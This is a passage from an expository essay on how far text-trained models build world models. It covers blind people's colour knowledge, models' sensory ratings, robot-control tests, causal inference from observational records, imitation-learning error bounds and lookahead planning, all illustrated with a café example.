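Text-trained networks form partial models of the world, which are most accurate where the text determines the situation and the training was varied. Some of these models affect what the network does, but the networks also learn shortcuts. Othello-GPT learned to track a board from lists of moves alone, so Sutton goes too far in claiming that language models represent only what people say. Sutskever's claim that good prediction requires understanding the underlying reality is also too strong, since a network can predict orbits almost perfectly without learning anything like gravity.

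A partial model is often good enough for routine decisions. To order bread for an ordinary wet Tuesday, the café's system needs only the link between rain and lower sales. It needs more if the council closes the road, because the effect on sales depends on why people come in. Regulars who walk from nearby flats will still turn up, but drivers who stop on their way to work won't. A system that has learned only the usual pattern would probably fail here, as the taxi network did after a wrong turn.

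The owner can run a version of Vafa and colleagues' consistency test before trusting the system with the order. They could describe the same day twice, as a list of facts and as a chatty message with the facts rearranged, and see whether the system orders the same number of loaves. Matching orders wouldn't prove that the number is right, but if the orders differ by 20 loaves, at least one of them is wrong.

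## How much sensory and physical knowledge comes through text

LeCun doubts that words carry enough knowledge of the physical world. People born blind offer a partial test, because they can learn about color only from what other people say and by reasoning about it. The 17th-century philosopher John Locke thought that a blind person might learn that marigolds are "yellow" and still believe the word described their texture.

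### What people born blind know about color

In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) asked 20 adults who were blind from birth to sort Braille cards naming 30 animals into piles by shape, then by skin texture, then by color. Sighted adults did the same with printed cards. The correlation between the two groups' sorting patterns was 0.81 for shape and 0.77 for texture, but only 0.35 for color, where 1 means the patterns were the same and 0 means they were unrelated.

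Color was also the easiest feature for sighted people to put into words. They labelled their color piles with a few shared terms but described shapes in many different ways. If blind people learned about animals mainly by remembering descriptions, they should have done best on color. Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people mostly infer an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is and where it lives. Someone who knows that a crow is a bird can infer that it has feathers and roughly what shape it is, but not that it is black.

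*Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly* (Barratt, 2021) describes a later study by some of the same researchers, which tested knowledge of color facts separately from understanding of why things have the colors they do. Only half of the blind participants said that bananas are yellow, while nearly all the sighted ones did. But both groups expected two strawberries or two stop signs to be the same color, and thought two books less likely to match. They also made similar guesses about invented objects from an imaginary island, such as green gems that powered things. In the National Eye Institute's *Blind People Can’t See Color but Understand It the Same Way* (2021), Bedny says that talking to people "conveys in-depth understanding of color better than arbitrary color facts".

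The brain also seems to treat knowledge gained with and without sight similarly. *Neural specialization for ‘visual’ concepts emerges in the absence of vision* reports no especially large differences between blind and sighted people's brain responses to words such as "flash" and "sparkle". But blind people don't always use what they know about color. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People’s Conceptual Representations* cites an experiment in which most blind participants could name the colors of fruit and vegetables but didn't use color to sort them into groups. Xun found something similar in language models, which often contain information that has no clear effect on their answers.

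In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* (2025), Hauptman, Keil and colleagues asked blind people, sighted people and GPT-4 how many colors each of 60 objects was likely to have. The objects came in pairs with similar shapes, such as a fairy-tale book and an instruction manual, but many colors helped only one object in each pair do its job. Blind people's estimates correlated with those of a sighted group at 0.59 on average, compared with 0.72 for other sighted people. Blind people gave more colors to objects like the fairy-tale book, and one explained that colors grab a child's attention.

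GPT-4's estimates correlated at about 0.5 with those of both blind and sighted people. For the difference in colors within each pair, its estimates correlated at 0.6 with blind people's answers but only 0.23 with sighted people's, which could be chance. GPT-4 also gave scrapbooking tape far more colors than people did. When asked about its estimate for the manual, it referred to "most I've seen", so its explanations are poor evidence of how it reached its answers.

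Language models do better than blind people on arbitrary facts. Hauptman and colleagues note that GPT-4 labels aardvarks brown and axolotls pink, presumably because it has read far more than anyone could hear in a lifetime. *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition* (Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero-Melis, 2019), a reply to the animal study, argued that sighted people's language doesn't help blind people learn typical animal colors. Everyday language can even mislead, because people tend to mention a color when it is unusual. Smaller models sometimes answer that bananas are green for this reason.

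Language can thus replace much of what one sense would have taught. It's less clear whether language can replace what all the senses teach, because people born blind can still hear, touch and move around. When they're told that elephants have rough skin, they already know what roughness feels like.

### How models rate the senses

A language model can lack all the senses, so it provides a more severe test. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared four models' ratings of about 4,400 words with existing human ratings on 18 scales. Seven scales covered qualities such as how pleasant, exciting or concrete the thing is. Six measured how much people experience it through a particular sense, including the sense of the body's internal state, and five measured how much they experience it by moving a particular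 part of the body. The models kept replying that they had no body, so Xu and colleagues reworded the question to ask how much "human beings" experience each thing.

They then checked whether a model agreed with individual people about as well as people agreed with each other. Counting each model on each scale as one case, they found no sign that the model did worse in 16 of 28 cases on the general scales, 4 of 24 on the sensory scales and 2 of 20 on the movement scales. GPT-4 was the model in all six of those sensory and movement cases.

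Xu and colleagues suggest that movement was hardest because people describe it less often and because understanding it may depend more on having a body. In their other analysis, they compared which words people and the two OpenAI models treated as similar. The correlation was only about 0.02 lower for the senses than for the general scales, but about 0.2 lower for movement.

GPT-4 and Google's Gemini were trained on images, while GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM were trained only on text before developers refined them with human feedback. In *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, the correlation with people's average ratings on the visual scale was 0.27 for GPT-3.5 and 0.76 for GPT-4. On the foot and leg scale, it was 0.38 for GPT-3.5 and 0.58 for GPT-4. GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5 was generally larger on scales more closely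 related to vision, and this relationship accounted for 70% of the variation in its lead. It accounted for 26% of the variation in Gemini's lead over PaLM.

This suggests that training on images helps, but GPT-4 also differed from GPT-3.5 in other ways, and OpenAI published little about them. Xu and colleagues also found that DeepSeek-V3, the predecessor of DeepSeek-V4, performed comparably to GPT-4. They cite this as support for their finding that models still struggle with the senses and movement. But DeepSeek-V3 is a text model, so the result also weakens the case for images. GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5 may have come mostly from better or larger-scale training. DeepSeek-V3 may also have gained some visual knowledge second-hand, from descriptions of images written by people or models.

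In the color study, Hauptman and colleagues treated their version of GPT-4 as trained only on text, but Xu and colleagues class GPT-4 as trained on images as well. If Xu and colleagues are right, the color study doesn't isolate what GPT-4 learned from text.

Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, found that training a model on people's sensory and movement ratings of words could bring its ratings much closer to theirs. They started with GPT-4o-mini, a small model that accepts images but whose ratings on the visual scale had a correlation of −0.08 with people's. After further training on ratings of about 2,400 words, its correlations with people's ratings of other words rose above 0.8 on 7 of the 11 sensory and movement scales. Training on Dutch ratings also improved its ratings of English words, and training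 only on sensory ratings improved its movement ratings too.

The model learned only from ratings that people had written down, not from new pictures or sensations. This supports the view that much of what text-trained models lack is information that people haven't written down. But when Wu and colleagues trained the model on questions and answers instead of ratings, its ratings hardly improved. The improvement from training on ratings may therefore have come partly from learning how people use a rating scale.

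The same models can look better or worse depending on how they are questioned. *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* found that models could predict how people judge sensations, although GPT-4 categorized the same color code differently in Russian and English. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) had 21 models list the properties of abstract concepts instead of rating them, and reports a large difference between the models and people.

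None of these tests involves a decision. Knowing how strongly people associate "ladder" with their legs isn't enough to judge whether a particular ladder will slip. A model could advise someone to check the ladder's feet, or fail to, regardless of how closely its ratings match people's.

### What training on images adds

A test of factual questions is closer to what advice requires. *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 30 models, some trained on images and some on text alone. The researchers wrote over 1,700 questions about sight, hearing, touch, taste, smell and the body's internal state, and also compared the vectors the models use to represent words. The models trained on images did no better on either task. Both kinds of models did worse on sight than on the other senses and struggled with questions about space.

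Xu and colleagues' results suggest that training on images makes a model's ratings more like people's, at least on scales related to vision. Yang and colleagues' results suggest that it may not lead to better answers. Yang and colleagues compared 30 models, while Xu and colleagues compared two pairs, so Yang's results are less likely to reflect the peculiarities of one model, though the 30 models also differed in ways other than training on images. Developers therefore can't count on adding images to the training data to improve a model's answers to questions in words.

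Images may still be very useful when the model has to look at something. A text-only model can explain how to tell whether bread is stale, but it needs someone to describe the loaf on the shelf. Whether a description is enough depends on the decision, and researchers can measure this with robots.

### Putting language models in charge of robots

Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026), in *Claude plays robotics*, gave twelve language models control of several robot bodies, mostly in simulation. The work, published by Anthropic in July 2026, covers models from five providers. Models of this kind have learned from images and through reinforcement learning as well as from text. Their failures therefore count against text-only learning more than their successes count in its favor. The tests used four control interfaces:

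| Interface | What the language model does | What controls the movement |
|---|---|---|
| Direct control | Chooses each force or small movement | The language model |
| Programmatic control | Writes a program that turns sensor readings into actions | The program |
| Reinforcement-learning supervision | Sets up the training of a new controller and its rewards | The new controller |
| Policy control | Gives instructions to an existing trained controller | The existing controller |

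The composite score, averaged across robot bodies and tasks, ranged from 0.115 for Claude Opus 4 to 0.389 for Claude Mythos Preview. It combines different measures, so it isn't a success rate, and it leaves out the navigation tests with a trained walking controller. Newer models generally did better, and developers have released stronger ones since July, so the scores probably understate what models could do by December.

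The models did poorly when they controlled a robot arm directly. The arm was fixed in a simulated kitchen, and a typical task was to put a plate on the stove. After each movement, the model received a picture and readings from the gripper's force sensors. Success rates ranged from 0% to 5.5%, with Mythos Preview the highest at 11 of 200 attempts. The newer models often got the arm to the right object before failing.

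Much of the difficulty was in locating objects. Berman and colleagues added a cursor that the model could move over the gripper's camera picture to find out which object was at that point and how far away it was. This raised Mythos Preview's success rate on ten of the tasks from 6% to 32%. Colored depth maps contained similar information but didn't reliably help. Measurements in words and numbers were therefore more useful to the model than another picture, although a sensor or the simulator still had to supply them.

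Legged robots were harder still. The strongest models wrote programs that balanced a four-legged robot for nearly two seconds, about the full length of the test. But when Berman and colleagues started the robot on its back, Claude Opus 4.6 never got it to stand. No model got the 29-joint humanoid to stand up from a collapsed position.

The simulator made conditions easier by pausing while the models chose their next action. Controlling the legged robots in real time would take about 83 decisions a second, but without extended reasoning, current models make one every 2.5 to 5 seconds. A program can keep adjusting the legs while the language model does nothing. Faster models alone wouldn't have solved the standing task, though, because the pause had already removed the time pressure. Berman and colleagues didn't pause the simulator for the arm, which can't fall over while it waits.

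Results were much better when a controller already trained to walk handled the movement. The best model then scored 54 out of 100 on eleven navigation tasks, such as finding a table or getting through a maze. The models' main weakness was losing track of the robot's position, and a compass reading in text helped all of them. The same weakness appeared on a real four-legged robot, which no model could steer around one loop of an office corridor. In one run, Opus 4.6 recognized a trash can but incorrectly placed it safely to the left and walked the robot into it.

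For the arm, Berman and colleagues used MolmoAct, a network trained to turn camera images and an instruction into arm movements. MolmoAct proposed each movement, and the language model could accept, change or replace it. Every language model completed far more tasks this way than by controlling the arm directly, but each did worse on the 40 standard tasks than MolmoAct did alone. The gain therefore came from MolmoAct, and the language models' changes to its proposed movements reduced it.

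Berman and colleagues also replaced the camera images with written descriptions from Gemini 3.1, which could see the scene. The older Claude models did better with the descriptions than with the images, while Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 did slightly worse and Gemini's performance dropped more. A good description contained everything the older models could get from an image, but the newer models were using details it left out. This is better evidence that images help with physical tasks than Yang and colleagues' questions are, though the benefit was small for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

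### Deciding what to do and controlling how it happens

Language models have no hands, but studies of people can show whether written help leads to hands-on skill. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) ran a randomized trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks. This fits Polanyi's view that words don't convey some practical knowledge. But a trial of this size could have missed a modest benefit, and newer models might help more.

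Together with the robot tests, this suggests that text-trained systems are generally much better at choosing a step that words can describe than at producing the movements to carry it out, which fits Moravec's paradox. Early robot projects divided the work this way. Scientific American's *Scientists Are Putting ChatGPT Brains Inside Robot Bodies* describes SayCan, a Google system in which a language model chose from a list of actions the robot could already perform. When a researcher who had just exercised asked for a drink and a snack, the model chose to find a water bottle and then an apple, and separate skills handled the driving and gripping.

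Some choices, such as where to hold a tool, are part of controlling a hand, but people also write about them. In another project in the Scientific American article, researchers at Princeton used GPT-3's descriptions of 27 tools to help train a simulated robot arm. Given a crowbar for the first time, a conventionally trained arm reached for the curved end, while the arm trained with the descriptions picked it up by the long end. GPT-3 had learned from text alone, so this is fairly direct evidence that text can improve a physical choice, although the arm also needed training to make the movement.

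Reading alone didn't prepare models for the planning in one of Berman and colleagues' navigation tests. The model received a map of an L-shaped corridor and had to write all the robot's commands before the robot set off. A trained controller handled the walking, but the model had no camera and couldn't correct the robot's course. Models generally struggled on the first try. After one practice run Mythos Preview did well, while the Opus models needed several. On a longer and harder course, neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 completed a single attempt, even after 20 practice runs. Berman and colleagues think the models had learned one sequence of commands, not how to plan in general. On the easy course, at least, the models lacked experience with this particular robot and corridor.

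Supervising MolmoAct also takes both decision-making and physical prediction, because deciding well whether to accept or reject a movement requires predicting what it will do. Mythos Preview's judgement was most useful on new tasks that MolmoAct, the trained controller, couldn't do alone. Mythos Preview completed a significant share of attempts at three such tasks, though with only 36 attempts per model the size of the benefit is uncertain. On familiar tasks, it overruled MolmoAct too often.

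Learning from text alone can fall short when a choice depends on a physical quantity that nobody has measured or written down. Suppose a café robot has to bring twelve cups to a table, either on one full tray or in two trips with half-full trays, which it practically never drops. If dropping the full tray is 40 times as bad as the delay from a second trip, the robot should carry everything at once only if its chance of dropping the full tray is below 1/40, or 2.5%. A system that has only read text can work out that rule and know that full trays are harder to balance, but without a record of this robot's drops, it can't know whether the robot drops 1% of full trays or 10%.

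The owner can get a good idea of how often the robot drops a full tray by having it make 20 trips with plastic cups of water. If it drops 10% of full trays, the chance of at least one accident is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. If it drops 1%, the chance is about 18%. One accident would be a good reason to make two trips, though 20 safe trips wouldn't quite prove that the full tray is worth the risk. Once the owner writes down the results, the system can use them to choose between one trip and two, even though it still couldn't carry the tray.

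## Learning what actions do from records of other people's actions

The owner of the café robot can learn how often it drops a full tray by testing it with full trays. A system that learns only from text has to rely on records of what other people did and what happened next. Learning from these records is hard because people usually have reasons for what they do, and those reasons can also affect the outcome.

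### Why more people die with a drug that works

Suppose half the patients with a disease have severe cases and half have mild ones, and doctors give a drug mostly to the severe patients.

| | Severe cases | Mild cases |
|---|---|---|
| Share who get the drug | 80% | 20% |
| Death rate with the drug | 30% | 5% |
| Death rate without it | 40% | 10% |

The drug helps both severe and mild cases. But of 1,000 patients, 400 severe and 100 mild cases get it, and 125 of those 500 die, or 25%. The 500 who go without it include only 100 severe cases, and 80 of the 500 die, or 16%. Someone who saw only these totals would conclude that the drug increases the risk of death.

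The 25% is the chance that a patient dies, given that a doctor chose to prescribe the drug. A hospital deciding whether to give it to everyone needs the chance of death if it brings that about, which is what do() means in the formula for a competent decision:

P(death | drug) = 0.30 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 25%

P(death | do(drug)) = 0.30 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 17.5%

The top line uses the share of severe cases among patients who got the drug. The bottom line uses the share among all patients, because giving people a drug doesn't make them severe cases. If nobody got the drug, 25% would die, so giving it to everyone would save 75 lives per 1,000 patients.

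More records of the same kind wouldn't correct the mistake. If another hospital assigned a different drug by coin toss, and that drug really did raise the death rate from 16% to 25%, its totals would be identical to the first hospital's. *Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) describes a general theorem that one can't determine what causes what from observations without adding assumptions about causes. A forecaster predicting what will happen if a government adopts some policy faces the same difficulty.

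### What writing adds to the numbers

Medical writing usually contains more than totals. If the case notes give each patient's severity, a reader can do the second calculation. A sentence like "we started the drug because her breathing was getting worse" is a sign that the treated patients were sicker to begin with. An explanation of how the drug works makes it less plausible that the drug kills patients. The best source is a trial that assigned the drug at random, if someone has run one, because the published report gives 17.5% and 25% directly.

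Zečević and colleagues call this a loophole in the theorem. In their example, someone could try to infer the effect of altitude on temperature from thousands of readings, or could read an encyclopedia article that says higher places are colder because they are higher. The article supplies the causal assumption that the readings lack, but a model that learns from such statements will also pick up false causal claims.

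A reader still has to know what to adjust for. Adjusting for severity before treatment is right, but adjusting for blood pressure an hour after the dose would be a mistake if the drug works partly by changing it. Sometimes the important fact isn't in the notes. Doctors might prescribe the drug to patients who look sicker than their charts suggest, relying on the kind of unwritten perception that Polanyi's argument is about. The sickness they saw but didn't record would then be a hidden cause of both the treatment and the death.

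A model may also fail to use good evidence when it has it. Xun (2026), in *Evidence-Type Competition*, trained small networks from scratch on invented worlds in which, as with the drug, the correlation pointed the opposite way from the true effect. A network that received only the results of interventions got the direction right in 41 of 50 worlds and reversed it in 4. When half the evidence was ordinary observation, a network got 18 right and reversed 19. Doubling the number of intervention results didn't solve the problem, but deleting the observations largely did. These networks had never read ordinary writing and had at most about a billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about leading models. Still, a hospital could check whether its system's advice changes when someone adds raw patient records to a trial report.

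### Mistaking one's own choice for an expert's

A model that has learned by imitating experts can also become overconfident about the results once it chooses for itself. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) calls this error a delusion and illustrates it with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. The expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens it. The model learns from records that show the expert finding a prize every time but leave out what the expert knew. When the model has to choose, it picks a box at random and then predicts a prize with certainty, although the real chance is 50%.

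The same thing could happen with the drug. Suppose a model recommends it without any information about how ill the patient is. If the model then treats its own recommendation like a doctor's, it will estimate an 80% chance that the case is severe instead of 50%, and may go on to recommend an intensive care bed. The estimate should stay at 50%, because the model's recommendation, unlike a doctor's prescription, isn't based on an examination of the patient and so gives no evidence of severity.

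Feedback doesn't always correct a model that mistakes its own actions for an expert's. Ortega and colleagues simulated five slot machines, one of which paid out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert played the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Such a model therefore treats each of its own plays as six-to-one evidence that it has chosen the best machine. A losing play is only three-to-one evidence against that, so the model's odds on a machine double even when it pays nothing. In two of three sample runs, the model settled on a bad machine. When it learned only from the payouts and didn't treat its own choices as evidence, it found the best machine in all three.

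The delusion disappears if the model has all the information the expert had, and it matters little if later observations soon reveal the missing facts. Otherwise, Ortega and colleagues propose that an expert should watch the model act and say at each step what they would have done. They conclude that imitation requires knowing the reasons for an action. Text has an advantage here over a recording of someone driving a car, because people often write their reasons down.

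*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) reports that further training on a model's own output also helps. The test was a padlock game in which the model had learned from experts who already knew the combination. Reinforcement learning also trains a model on its own attempts, so the leading models of 2026 are probably less prone to these delusions than a pure text predictor would be, though that improvement comes from acting rather than reading.

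### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Imitators can also get into situations that their experts avoided. The notebooks of a well-run café may contain no advice on what to do with 300 stale loaves, because the manager never ordered that many. A system that orders too many has no example to imitate and may make another mistake.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an earlier proof by Ross and Bagnell of how bad this can get. If an imitator errs with probability ε in the situations the expert meets, and each step of a task can cost at most 1, then over T steps it will do worse than the expert by at most

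T² × ε

The square isn't just a pessimistic guess, because in some tasks the cost really does grow that way. Suppose an imitator makes one error per 1,000 steps while it is on the expert's path, and in the worst case gets every step wrong once it has left that path:

| Length of task | Average mistakes if it recovers at once | Average mistakes if it never recovers |
|---|---|---|
| 100 steps | 0.1 | 4.9 |
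| 200 steps | 0.2 | 18.8 |

Doubling the length nearly quadruples the mistakes in the last column. The network that Vafa and colleagues trained on the shortest routes through Manhattan behaved similarly, since a single detour often made it fail.

Ross and colleagues' remedy is an algorithm called DAgger. The learner acts, and the expert says what they would have done in each situation the learner reached. The algorithm adds these answers to the training data, retrains the learner and repeats the process. The bound then becomes roughly

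u × T × ε

where u is the most that one mistake can cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If an expert could put things right in a few steps, u is small and the cost grows only in proportion to the task's length. If a mistake is irreversible, u can be as large as T, and the square returns. Learning from corrections therefore helps most with mistakes like over-ordering bread, and least with mistakes like a fatal dose.

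Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that plain imitation can do better than the older analysis suggests. Ross and Bagnell took the error rate as given, whereas Foster and colleagues asked how well an imitator will do after a given number of demonstrations. They proved that its shortfall grows only in proportion to the task's length under four conditions:

- Training uses the same logarithmic penalty as language-model training.
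- The expert always does the same thing in the same situation.
- The imitator uses the same parameters at every step.
- The imitator is capable of reproducing the expert's policy exactly.

Their analysis looks at whole demonstrations instead of single steps. An imitator that would depart from the expert anywhere in a demonstration gives that demonstration a lower probability, so training on enough demonstrations makes any departure unlikely. A longer task then matters only because a departure can spoil more steps. If the total possible loss is fixed, length doesn't matter. Under the same conditions, having an expert correct the learner doesn't, in general, improve results further. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, imitators did no worse on longer tasks. The results for generating text were similar but less clear.

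Error can still grow with the square of the task's length when the expert's choices vary, or when each step needs a separate rule. Ordinary writing is also a poor fit for the conditions that prevent this growth. Different people make different choices in similar situations, and a model can't exactly reproduce the choices of a doctor who relied on something the notes leave out. Foster and colleagues have removed a reason to think that imitation must fail on long tasks, but they haven't shown that reading is enough to learn such tasks.

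### Learning how to experiment by reading

A model can learn to run experiments without having run any itself. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023), a network learned to imitate an expert who worked with systems of five linked variables. In each system, the expert first changed every variable in turn to see what it affected, then used the results to make one chosen variable as large as possible.

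The training data contained no system in which variable D affected variable E, even indirectly. Lampinen and colleagues then gave the network new systems in which D was the strongest influence on E, and let it change the variables itself. It found the link through these experiments and earned close to the maximum reward. Simple rules, such as repeating whatever had produced the highest value so far, explained its choices less well than the expert's full strategy did.

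Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a language model trained only to predict text. They described a game in which an object's color, shape or texture secretly determined whether picking it up earned a reward. Chinchilla read four worked examples in which the deciding feature was always one of the same two, then played a game in which it was the third. It could choose suitable experiments and use the results, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning. This is direct evidence that a model can learn a method of finding things out from text alone.

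Zečević and colleagues are more skeptical. They call language models "causal parrots" and conjecture that a model answers a causal question correctly only when its training text contained the causal fact. Lampinen and colleagues reply that text is full of other people's experiments, and that the results of an experiment are still evidence of causation, not just correlation, for someone who only reads about them.

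The parrot argument works well for a question about altitude and temperature, but less well for some of Zečević and colleagues' own results. GPT-4 correctly answered all six of their questions about chains of causes involving invented things called "Quab", "Blaong" and "Wahrg". It can't have read facts about those things, though it had certainly read arguments of the same form. The network that discovered D's effect on E is a stronger counterexample, because its training data excluded that fact.

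But the network had to act to discover the new effect. In a follow-up experiment, watching the variables without changing them wasn't enough. Someone can therefore learn from reading how to find a new effect without learning what the effect is. Lampinen and colleagues also used small systems with few possible experiments. They expect that models with active training will generally develop more robust strategies.

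### Why coping with change takes causal knowledge

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that an agent can keep making good decisions under a wide enough range of changes only if it has learned what causes what. Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have already received some treatment. To judge these patients' risks without trial and error, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms.

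The drug example illustrates how the proof works. Suppose the figures above are chances of needing intensive care, not of dying, and a hospital's system should prepare a bed whenever the chance is above 20%. The hospital tells the system that a ward has given the drug to a share q of its patients, chosen at random. The true chance is 25% − 7.5% × q, so a good system prepares beds when q is low and stops once q passes two thirds. A system that relied on the raw totals would calculate 16% + 9% × q, so it would prepare no beds when q is low and start once q passes 44%.

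The point where the system switches therefore shows what effect it attributes to the drug. Richens and Everitt show that, in almost all cases, asking an ideal agent enough questions like this would reveal every causal link that bears on its goal. Asking an agent that falls slightly short of the ideal would reveal an approximate model that might miss weak links. This result applies even to agents that make only a single decision, but it requires the world to change, whereas the later theorem by Richens and colleagues concerned agents that pursue long-term goals in a world whose rules stay the same.

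Richens and Everitt make the strong assumption that the agent knows what has changed and can cope with changes to every relevant part of its environment. They also assume that the decision doesn't alter the situation it responds to. For example, preparing a bed doesn't make anyone sicker. They expect the result to extend to decisions that do alter the situation.

Like the later theorem, this one does not specify whether the agent got its knowledge from books. But Richens and Everitt point out that no agent can learn a causal model that its training data do not determine. If all the text about a drug is consistent with the drug being either helpful or harmful, a system trained on that text can only guess how patients on a new ward will fare with it.

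### How current models do

Current models are very good at the parts of causal reasoning that textbooks teach. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) gave twelve models short stories about invented situations, along with data and software to analyze it. All twelve were almost perfect at identifying from the stories which things affected which.

The models were worse at recognizing when the data couldn't answer the question. Their most common reasoning error was to claim that an effect could be calculated when it couldn't, like judging the drug without knowing who was severely ill. Even models that answered nearly every answerable question correctly declined only about half of the unanswerable ones. On the more realistic of two exams, the best model, GPT-6 Astra, passed 96% of the questions with a definite answer, including those where the correct response was to decline. The others passed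 between 59% and 81%.

Choosing which experiments to run is harder still. Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *ACED*, simulated failing production systems such as greenhouses and data centers. Each had about 25 controls, and an agent had 15 experiments in which to find the cause and recommend a repair. To pass, it had to restore at least 90% of what the best repair would have restored and also explain the cause adequately. Chen and colleagues gave the controls realistic names but assigned their effects at random, so knowing about real greenhouses was no help. These are some of the results from each model's first run:

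| Model | Tested a control that mattered on its own | Tried a working repair | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 94% | 50% | 41% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59% | 39% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57% | 6% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 50% | 4% | 2% |

When Chen and colleagues spelled out the causal question in a separate test, Gemini 3.1 Pro got 96% right. Evidently it could interpret experiments but had trouble choosing which ones to run. GPT-6 Astra usually found a control that mattered but then often missed the right dose or a second control. No model repaired more than 6% of the systems with two independent causes. A simple program that ranked the controls by their correlation with the output, then tested them, repaired nearly as many systems as GPT-6 Astra, though it explained the causes poorly.

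The models in the table have learned from more than text, so these failures count against text-only learning as well. Some of the failures come from the harness, though, because agents normally saw only their latest result and their own notes. When Chen and colleagues let GPT-6 Astra see its full history, its pass rate rose from 41% to 56%. The random effects also make the test harder than a real greenhouse, where reading about plants would narrow the search.

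Deb, Shah and Krishnan (2026) likewise found in *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* that a standard algorithm mapped causes and effects more accurately than Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 when each had only a few interventions. GPT-5.4 scored slightly below a random guess. Deb and colleagues regard their results more as a check on the benchmark than as an evaluation of the models, and stronger models have come out since.

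### When to look it up and when to try it

People can learn an action's effect second-hand if somebody has tested it or has recorded the reasons behind enough choices, and if they can adapt the result to their own situation. The drug meets these conditions. In a hospital where only 10% of patients are severe cases, giving it to everyone instead of no one would cut the death rate by 5.5 percentage points, not 7.5. A reader can work this out from the published rates and the local share of severe cases. One doctor could hardly discover the drug's effect alone, because the difference between 17.5% and 25% would reach twice its standard error only with about 240 patients in each group.

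When an action's effect depends on local facts that nobody has recorded, people have to run their own trial to learn it. For example, the café's owner can't learn from a book whether moving the bread next to the door would increase bread sales at that café. The owner could toss a coin each morning to decide where the bread goes, so that the choice doesn't depend on the weather or the day of the week. A system that has read about randomized trials can suggest this.

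The smaller the effect, the longer the trial must run. If daily demand has a standard deviation of 14 loaves, as in the earlier example, an effect of 14 loaves a day would reach twice its standard error after about 8 days of each arrangement. An effect of 4 loaves would need about 98 days of each, or more than six months in all. For effects that small, the owner may do better to rely on other cafés' written results, if there are any.

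## Whether lookahead makes up for missing experience

The café's owner could need more than six months to test whether the bread should go next to the door. A system that could accurately predict the results would have an answer in minutes. The case for learning from text relies on this kind of lookahead, which helps only if the predictions are accurate enough and the system uses them well.

### How lookahead works

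Most lookahead methods follow roughly the same steps:

1. The system proposes several actions it could take now.
2. A world model predicts the situation that each action would lead to.
3. The system scores those situations by how much they help with the goal.
4. It repeats the process from the most promising situations, looking as many steps ahead as it can afford.
5. It carries out only the first action of the best plan, observes what happens and plans again.

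A language model can do the proposing, predicting and scoring. *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* (2023) introduced an early method of this kind, called RAP. One model suggests an action in a puzzle, then predicts what the puzzle will look like afterwards, without touching the real puzzle. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026) explains that RAP scores each step by multiplying two ratings:

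r = r₁^α × r₂^(1−α)

One rating reflects the probability the model assigns to the action, and the other reflects how much progress the action makes. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets their relative weight. Because the ratings are multiplied, an action with a very low rating on either gets a low score.

Checking every plan soon becomes impractical. A café that chooses among three order sizes each day has 3⁷, or 2,187, possible plans for a week. RAP therefore uses Monte Carlo tree search, which spends most of its predictions on promising plans. In the usual version, the search next explores the action with the highest value of

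Q + w × √(ln N / n)

Here Q is the average score of the plans tried so far that begin with that action, n is how often the search has tried it, and N is how often the search has reached the situation. w controls how much the search favors actions it has rarely tried. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of world models in text, reports that RAP let a model with 33 billion parameters beat GPT-4 at a block-stacking puzzle when GPT-4 reasoned in words without a search.

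*Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (2024) describes WebDreamer, which applies a simpler method to websites. Tree search on a live website has to keep backtracking to try other actions, which is slow and sometimes impossible. WebDreamer instead has GPT-4o, which learned from images as well as text, describe how the page would change after each possible action. It then takes the action with the best predicted result. It did substantially better than agents that only reacted to the current page, and was competitive with tree search and four to five times as efficient. A much smaller model, trained on 3.1 million synthetic examples of web use, did about as well as GPT-4o, and did better after further training on the particular sites.

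### How errors build up

If a world model predicts each step correctly with probability p, and its errors are independent, it predicts n steps in a row correctly with probability pⁿ.

| Accuracy per step | 5 steps right | 20 steps right | 100 steps right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

Real errors are rarely independent, because a wrong prediction becomes the starting point for the next one. Similarly, an imitator's mistake can lead it into situations its expert never met. But some errors don't matter, such as getting the color of a web page's banner wrong. Useful lookahead with language models has often been short. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* describes a system that looked up tutorials to help it predict what would happen on a computer desktop. Its predictions stayed useful for about three steps.

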